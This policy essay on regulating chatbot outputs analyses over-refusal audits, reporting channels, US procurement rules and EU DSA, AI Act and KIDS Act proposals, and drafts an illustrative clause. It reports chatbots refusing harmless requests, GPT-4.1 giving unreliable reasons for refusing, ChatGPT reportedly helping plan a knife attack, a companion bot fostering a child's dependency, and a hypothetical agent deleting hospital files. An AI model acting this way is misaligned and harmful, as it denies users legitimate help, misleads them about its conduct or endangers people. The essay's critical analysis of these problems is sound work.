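A company could start by publishing what its service refuses, what it answers only in part and when it switches to a weaker model, along with a dated record of changes. Outsiders would then know whether a jump in refusals about abortion came from a new policy or a fault. The company wouldn't have to reveal how its filters detect content. Published rules are especially important because users can't rely on the reason a model gives, as GPT-4.1's remarks about length show.

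Lawmakers could also set a ceiling on over-refusal, as China does with its 5 per cent limit. But a service can meet such a limit overall and still refuse far more questions on one subject or from one group of users. DeepSeek's overall rate of about 2.5 per cent would be within the limit, although it refused 31 per cent of pages on sensitive Chinese topics. Suppose nurses ask 2 per cent of a service's harmless questions and it refuses 30 per cent of those. These refusals add only 0.6 percentage points to its overall rate, so the service could still pass easily.

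A ceiling should therefore apply separately to each subject and language. A test covering Dai and colleagues' 52 categories in ten languages, with 300 questions for each combination, would need 156,000 questions. The researchers paid between $150 and $210 to send GPT-5 their 3,121 pages once. At that price per item, the larger test would cost about $7,500 to $10,500, which a large company can easily afford, though this excludes the work of writing questions and grading answers.

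With 520 combinations to test, some will fail by chance. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing wrongly, about 26 would do so in each round. The tester should repeat each failed test with new questions before anyone orders a repair or a fine.

Outside auditors have much less money than AI companies. Dai and colleagues estimate that testing two OpenAI models and DeepSeek weekly would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating each request often enough to measure random variation could make this a hundred times higher. Companies could pay for the audits, as very large services already do under the DSA, provided someone else chooses the questions.

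Auditors also need to test the service people actually use. Dai and colleagues had to imitate ChatGPT by combining the model's results with those of OpenAI's separate filter. Noels and colleagues tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and again with the default filters that ordinary users can't change. The refusal rate was much higher in the second test, which they attribute to the filters. But the tests used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

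Invented requests can't show how many real people a service refuses, because they may be requests that hardly anyone makes, such as asking a chatbot to repeat an entire Wikipedia page. Stanusch and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers data. The most useful data would be counts of real refusals by subject, language and type of control, which companies could publish without showing anyone's conversations. Researchers would still need to read a sample of refused requests to judge how many were harmless, which would require the users' consent or careful removal of personal details.

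### Turning reports into tests

Users know about problems that no tester has thought of, so a reporting channel is useful even if it doesn't rule on individual cases. The voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for ways for users and affected communities to "report problems and appeal system outcomes" (*Measure* 3.3, in the part on testing). Developers should then include the results in their measurements of the system. NIST suggests counting appeals by type and result, and measuring how many people know they can give feedback.

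The item covers every kind of AI system, including those that decide on loans or jobs, so its mention of appeals doesn't mean that every chatbot refusal should be open to appeal. It also includes no deadlines or rules on who should decide. NIST is revising the framework and could distinguish reports from appeals more clearly.

Suppose a nurse reports that a chatbot won't explain the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A tester writes 50 versions of her question and finds that the service refuses 30 of them. The company can then adjust its classifier, check that it still blocks harmful requests, and add the 50 questions to its permanent tests so that a later update doesn't bring the fault back. It can also tell everyone who reported the problem that it has been fixed. Similarly, the State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on its own use of AI, says that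 whoever is responsible for a system should be able to promise that "a human will actually see" a report and that repeated problems will change the system.

The US government's procurement rules require less. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told federal agencies in December 2025 to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The memo exempts national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to create a process for their users to report outputs that break either principle. They must also ask each vendor for a feedback channel, but a general email inbox is enough.

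The memo doesn't require anyone to answer a report, test the problem or publish the results. It also doesn't clearly cover most wrongful refusals. A model that declined to discuss one party's policies might not be neutral, but a block on a question about painkillers is neither false nor partisan. Agencies may ask which outputs a vendor's filters restrict, but they don't have to. At most, they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation they have identified. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

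Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that complaints usually go only to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. She wants reports to go to the government or the public. Her description is slightly too harsh, because agencies must have their own reporting process, although they could just forward complaints to the vendor. Her criticism of the testing is stronger, because the memo lets vendors supply their own scores without requiring an independent check, so a company can choose the tests on which its model does best.

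The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, went further in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would let the government run its own automated tests on the live system at any time and keep the questions secret. Secrecy would prevent a company from training its model to pass, but also from challenging a badly written question. The government could solve this by publishing each set of questions once it has replaced them.

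### Who decides which refusals are wrong?

Testers can count refusals fairly easily, but they disagree about which ones are mistakes. Stanusch and colleagues consider Copilot's high blocking rate in English a success and want Microsoft to match it in other languages, because chatbots can give voters false information or write propaganda. Someone who mainly wants voters to get answers would prefer the lower rate in Greek. Copilot's blocking rate later fell to around 30 per cent, which made the four retested languages more alike, but the researchers still considered this a change for the worse.

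The GSA draft would have licensed the government to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and required that it "must not refuse" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor would not have had to retrain its model. *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* objected that allowing any lawful purpose leaves "a critical governance gap". For example, if tracking peaceful protesters were lawful, a vendor could not have relied on its own rule against such tracking.

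GSA later changed the clause. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the version it issued around 1 October took account of some public comments. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that industry groups had asked for some of the changes and that the clause would take effect on 19 October. The draft therefore shows what GSA first proposed, not what contractors now have to do.

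A company's own rules are a better starting point for judging over-refusal than the law, which is a poor general test because a homework helper for children should be free to refuse lawful erotic stories. If a service promises to answer medical questions but refuses 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the company can hardly deny the mistake. But this test misses rules that are themselves too broad, such as the biology block on Fable 5.

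Lawmakers could cap refusals that break a company's published rules, and require the company to report how much lawful material those rules exclude. Customers, journalists and regulators could then argue about the rules themselves. In a few subjects, such as basic medical information, lawmakers might decide that a general chatbot must answer, although in the US such a duty would face a free-speech challenge. Nurses and doctors should help choose the test questions, and the auditor should publish any questions they disagree about.

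A ceiling also gives companies a reason to disguise refusals. A model could reply to every difficult question with two vague sentences and have a refusal rate of zero. Graders should therefore check whether the answer contains the information the user asked for and whether it is correct. Without the check for correctness, a chatbot that gives the wrong voting rules would score better than one that sends voters to the election authority.

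### Errors that need an individual remedy

Fixing the system is enough when the person wrongly refused can benefit from the fix and has lost little in the meantime. The medical student whose anatomy picture was blocked, for example, can reword his request today, and if the company fixes the filter, he and every other student will get the picture next week.

Douek's argument for regulating whole systems is weaker when the error is tied to a particular person rather than to the question asked. People whom a company has wrongly banned, warned, classed as children or denied less restricted access still need someone to review their case. So does a person if a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation about them, because a lower average error rate doesn't stop the accusation.

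A single refusal can also need human review when the user has no other way to get the service. If a benefits office makes people apply through a chatbot and the chatbot refuses to discuss a disabled applicant's medical condition, she could miss a deadline and lose a month's income. Depending on the use, Oregon's policy requires that people be able to take problems with higher-risk systems to a human for review and response, though the state is still working out the details. The office should let her finish the application with a staff member and treat it as on time.

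## Where should the law draw the line?

An applicant who can't get past a benefits office's chatbot needs a different remedy from a user whose post a social network has removed, so lawmakers must decide where the rules on generating material end and the rules on moderating it begin. Most detailed proposals concern EU law, because the DSA already has strong moderation rules, which only partly fit chatbots.

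### The main proposals

In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) proposed extending the core of the DSA to such models. AI companies would have to run notice-and-action procedures and give priority to reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators have approved to report illegal material. Models with very many users would also need full audits. The paper's main argument is that generated hate speech is hard to stop once it reaches a social network or a closed WhatsApp group, so the law should apply when the model produces it.

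Notice and action serves that aim poorly because it starts only after somebody has seen the output. It also suits models less well than stored posts, because a host can delete a post, but a model can repeat a false claim in different words. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) predicts that copyright law's takedown system would suffer "transplant rejection" if lawmakers applied it to generative AI. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's idea of "notice-and-blocking" for false and defamatory claims, which seems to suit generative AI better.

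Trusted flaggers can't see private chats, so they would have to find bad outputs through their own tests. They may lack the money for this, judging by the title of a study of existing flaggers, *There is literally zero funding* (2026).

Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) proposes that AI companies take on the DSA's duties on notices, transparency and systemic risk in return for a host's protection from liability for illegal content. Its strongest argument is that the AI Act isn't enough. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a model before anyone builds it into a product. They don't extend to the product's interface, where a chatbot can warn a suicidal user, stop the conversation or contact emergency services.

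The trade's protection from liability is harder to defend. Someone defamed in a post can still sue the user who wrote it, but when a chatbot invents an accusation, there is no such user, as the Munich judges noted in the case about Google's AI summaries. The article presents the protection as a way to avoid strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. But lawmakers could instead choose ordinary negligence, under which the company pays only if its safeguards were poor.

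A student thesis by Ershad Tavanadoost (2026), *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI*, proposes a new legal class, the "Enhanced Generative Intermediary", for services that both provide access to information and create it. She argues that the law will become unpredictable if courts keep stretching categories designed for passive intermediaries. She would give each company duties in proportion to its actual influence over the result. That principle is useful when several companies contribute to one product, but she calls the class a conceptual tool and doesn't list specific duties.

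In *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, Kaun (2026), who works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), proposes treating chatbots as hosts for now. The EU would later add a chatbot category to the Digital Services Act (DSA) that would apply whether or not a chatbot spreads material to the public. Chatbot companies would then have a host's duties, as well as duties to avoid manipulative design, protect minors, assess risks, undergo audits and share data with researchers. Slides from CCDH (2026) recommend adding the category in the 2027 review of the DSA.

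Kaun applies her list to the case of a Finnish 16-year-old who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on classmates. She suggests that a ban on manipulative design would have removed ChatGPT's suggested follow-up questions and perhaps shortened the conversation. That might have helped, but the more serious failure was that ChatGPT assisted with the planning at all. Only the risk assessments on her list would address that, and they leave the choice of safeguards largely to the company.

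The remaining option is to apply product-safety duties to generation and platform duties to distribution. Australia's code on pornography and self-harm material already works roughly this way. The closest EU version is the KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the DSA's authorities would supervise social networks and app stores, while the AI Act's authorities would supervise AI companions and general chatbots.

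The Commission's proposal distinguishes between types of service, though, rather than between making content and sharing it. It also divides chatbots into two categories. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, objects that the boundaries of these categories are hard to predict and that the same duties apply to both. This is a reason to base the line on what happens to an output rather than on the type of chatbot that produced it.

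### Seven test cases

The table shows who would owe which duty under each proposal. The column for a new class uses Kaun's duties, since Ershad Tavanadoost specifies none.

| Case | Extend notice and action | Host's duties and protection | New chatbot class | Split duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answer | AI company acts on notices | AI company acts on notices and, if large, assesses risks | AI company assesses risks and protects minors | AI company prevents harmful answers |
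| Conversation published by link | AI company acts on notices about the page and the model | AI company removes the page once notified | AI company removes the page and assesses risks | AI company removes the page and repairs the model |
| Custom bot in a store | AI company acts on notices about the bot | AI company removes the bot once notified | AI company removes the bot and assesses its risks | Store moderates the listing; AI company prevents harmful answers |
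| Bot replying publicly on a social network | Network and AI company act on notices | Network and AI company act on notices, with protection for both | Network moderates; AI company assesses risks | Network removes the reply; AI company prevents the next one |
| Search answer that summarises a page | Search company acts on notices | Search company acts on notices and, if large, assesses risks | Search company assesses risks as a search engine and as a chatbot | Search company is responsible for the summary, the website for its page |
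| Business using a model through an API | Business and developer share the work | Business has a host's duties for its own product | Business assesses its product's risks | Both prevent harmful answers, within their control |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Only the user, once the developer has no influence | Nobody, unless someone offers it as a service | Nobody, unless someone offers it as a service | Developer builds in safeguards before release |

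### Private and shared conversations

Notice rarely helps a person harmed by a chatbot's private answer to someone else. If a chatbot tells an employer that an applicant is a thief, the applicant can't report an answer she doesn't know about. Under the Verfassungsblog proposal, the company would also be protected until it learned of the accusation, so she might have nobody to sue.

Split duties handle this case better, because the company has to test and improve its model before anyone complains. But they miss harm that builds up over time if lawmakers judge each answer separately. Roeingh describes a companion bot that remembers a child was lonely, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months the child may come to depend on the bot.

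Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would regulate chatbot design. It would forbid features that simulate relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. By default, it would also stop a chatbot from reusing what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature (JCOTS, 2026) also favours rules on design features over rules on content. Design rules aren't enough on their own, however, because a chatbot with no memory and no simulated affection can still state the wrong dose of a medicine.

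Kaun's class would put some of these private chats under two laws. A company would have to protect minors under both the DSA and the KIDS Act, and a different authority would enforce each.

Notice works much better once a user publishes a conversation by link, because the page has an address and the company can delete it. But if the link circulates in a closed group, the DSA's rules on trusted flaggers and outside dispute settlement don't apply, as Hacker and colleagues point out. Under split duties, the company has to both remove the page and repair the model. Both are needed because deleting the page doesn't affect the model's next answer.

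### Bots in stores and on social networks

Suppose a user lists a "diet coach" in a bot store, with hidden instructions to praise fasting. The store can check the bot's name, description and instructions as it would any other user's material. But the harm happens later, when the AI company's model writes answers in private chats. A store with only moderation duties could miss a bot whose instructions look harmless, and an AI company with only output duties could fix some answers but leave the bot in the store.

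Splitting the duties covers both the listing and the bot's answers, and the duties overlap only when the bot's instructions caused the harm. The split may still not cover the person who built the bot. A hobbyist is not a deployer under the AI Act, so product-safety law imposes no duties on them. The store can remove the bot or suspend its builder under moderation rules, which is probably enough for most hobbyists.

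A bot that replies publicly on a social network generates and publishes content in a single step. Verfassungsblog observes that the European Commission may be able to act against X over Grok's images but not against Grok itself. The proposed protection from liability would create a worse gap, because a single corporate group could write an unlawful reply, publish it to millions of people and owe the victim nothing until someone complained. If the duties were split, the AI company would have to prevent such replies and the network would have to remove any that got through.

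The risk of double regulation is greatest for systemic risks, because both the DSA and the AI Act require companies to assess them. *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) explains how the AI Act limits this overlap. If a model built into a very large platform or search engine meets the DSA's risk duties, the law presumes that it also meets the AI Act's, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

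The KIDS Act would also prohibit social networks from switching on a built-in chatbot automatically or displaying it prominently, and would require them to make opting out easy. Lawmakers could extend the AI Act's presumption to these rules where they address the same risk. Governments have raised the problem of overlapping rules before. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2026, Slovenia supported a ban on generating malicious content but warned against duplicating existing EU law.

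### Search answers

A search answer mixes a website's claims with a model's wording. If the law splits the duties, the website is responsible for what it published and the search company for what its model added. This split is hard to apply when the model accurately summarizes a false page, because the model added nothing false but gave the claim a new audience. Notifying the company is useful here, because the person concerned can repeat the search and the company can compare the summary with its source.

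Newspapers could also lose most of their visitors even if every summary were accurate, and checking summaries one by one would miss this harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, since this affects which publishers people see. The DSA's risk duties suit this problem better than an output-safety test does, so very large search engines should remain subject to them under any reform. If the EU also created Kaun's chatbot class, it would need to specify which assessment a service like ChatGPT has to carry out, or its provider would do the same work twice.

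### Models that someone else runs

Many businesses use a model through an *API* (application programming interface), a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. If an insurer builds its customer chatbot this way, customers will complain to the insurer. A notice duty on the developer alone would miss most complaints, and one on the insurer alone would leave faults in the model unfixed.

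Hacker and colleagues would require the two companies to document how they cooperate and to disclose the main points. The companies would also be jointly liable, so an injured customer could claim the full amount from either, though neither would be liable for things beyond its influence. This is the most practical of the proposals for the API case because it stops the companies from sending the customer back and forth.

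Regulating both the developer and the insurer can block more of customers' harmless requests. If each company's filter wrongly blocks a different 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 1 per cent. The law should let the insurer rely on the developer's filter for a given harm if tests of the finished chatbot show that the filter works.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer loses influence over that copy. Hacker and colleagues would hold only users responsible from then on. The DSA-based proposals don't cover a private copy, because nobody is providing a service. The website that distributes the file is a host and can remove it, but removing it doesn't affect copies that people already have.

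Only splitting the duties puts an obligation on the developer, and that obligation has to apply before release, through measures such as filtering the training data. Anyone who later turns their copy of the model into a public app should take on the output duties. Someone who alters a copy at home and keeps the results private is answerable only under criminal law. This case carries little risk of double regulation.

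### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration, not taken from any law or proposal. It splits the duties, uses a reporting procedure from the notice model, and does not give AI companies the protection that hosts get for what the companies' own systems publish.

1. An *output* is text, an image, sound, video or code that an AI system generates, or alters in substance, at someone's request. A summary is an output. An exact quotation that names its source is not.
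2. Anyone who offers an AI system to others must take reasonable steps, within their control, to prevent the outputs listed in the schedule. They must also correct failures that they discover or that anyone reports.
3. When someone makes an output available to any person other than the one who requested it, the law on user content applies to each service that stores or spreads it. The duty in paragraph 2 continues. A company whose own system publishes an output may not claim a host's protection for it.
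4. A user whose account a company restricts may have a person review the decision. Anyone whom an output depicts or describes may ask the company to stop producing it, and the company must give a reasoned answer within 21 days. A company need not review a single refusal unless its system is the only way to obtain a service.

In the photograph example, paragraph 2 would apply to the image service as soon as the man asked for the altered picture. Paragraph 3 would apply to the social network when he posted it, but the image service would still have to repair its safeguards. Under paragraph 4, his colleague could demand an answer from the image service even without an account.

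### Where the clause fails

The words "alters in substance" will cause disputes over mixed authorship. Suppose a user writes that the police "questioned" a neighbour, and a network's writing tool changes this to "charged", making the post defamatory. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata note that the DSA doesn't deal with posts that a built-in tool has significantly modified. A court would have to ask whether the user or the tool added the harmful part, and the company may not have kept a record of the user's draft.

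Paragraph 3 covers harmless sharing but does too little about private abuse. If a woman emails a chatbot's recipe to her sister, the law on user content technically applies, although it would have no consequences. If a boy sends a fake nude image of a classmate to 20 friends through a private messaging app, responsibility passes to a service with very few moderation duties. Lawmakers could extend those duties to closed groups, an option Hacker and colleagues suggest reconsidering, but enforcing them might mean scanning private messages. Without that change, the classmate's main protection is the generator's duty to refuse to create the image.

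The clause also assumes that a person decides to share an output. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can publish a post or send an email without anyone approving it. Changing "someone" to "someone or an AI system" would cover those cases. But paragraph 1 covers only material, so an agent's deletion of a hospital's files would not count as an output. Adding actions to the definition would turn a clause about content into a general law on AI agents.

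The schedule also misses slow harm, for a similar reason. It can list instructions for self-harm, but a lonely child can become dependent on a chatbot through many friendly messages, none of which would belong on the list. Preventing this needs a separate rule on how services are designed. Such a rule would be hard to write because, as Roeingh points out, nobody can say exactly when attachment becomes dependency.

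The exception for refusals is easy to exploit. A benefits office could keep a telephone line that nobody answers and argue that its chatbot isn't the only way to apply. The law would have to require an alternative that works within the applicant's deadline.

Finally, a "within their control" standard favours developers who give up control. A company that runs a model on its own servers has to monitor and repair it, while one that publishes the weights of an identical model has little to do after release. Lawmakers could assess how much control developers have on the day of release and require more testing from anyone who plans to publish weights. That would narrow the difference, but it would also raise costs for small developers and university groups.
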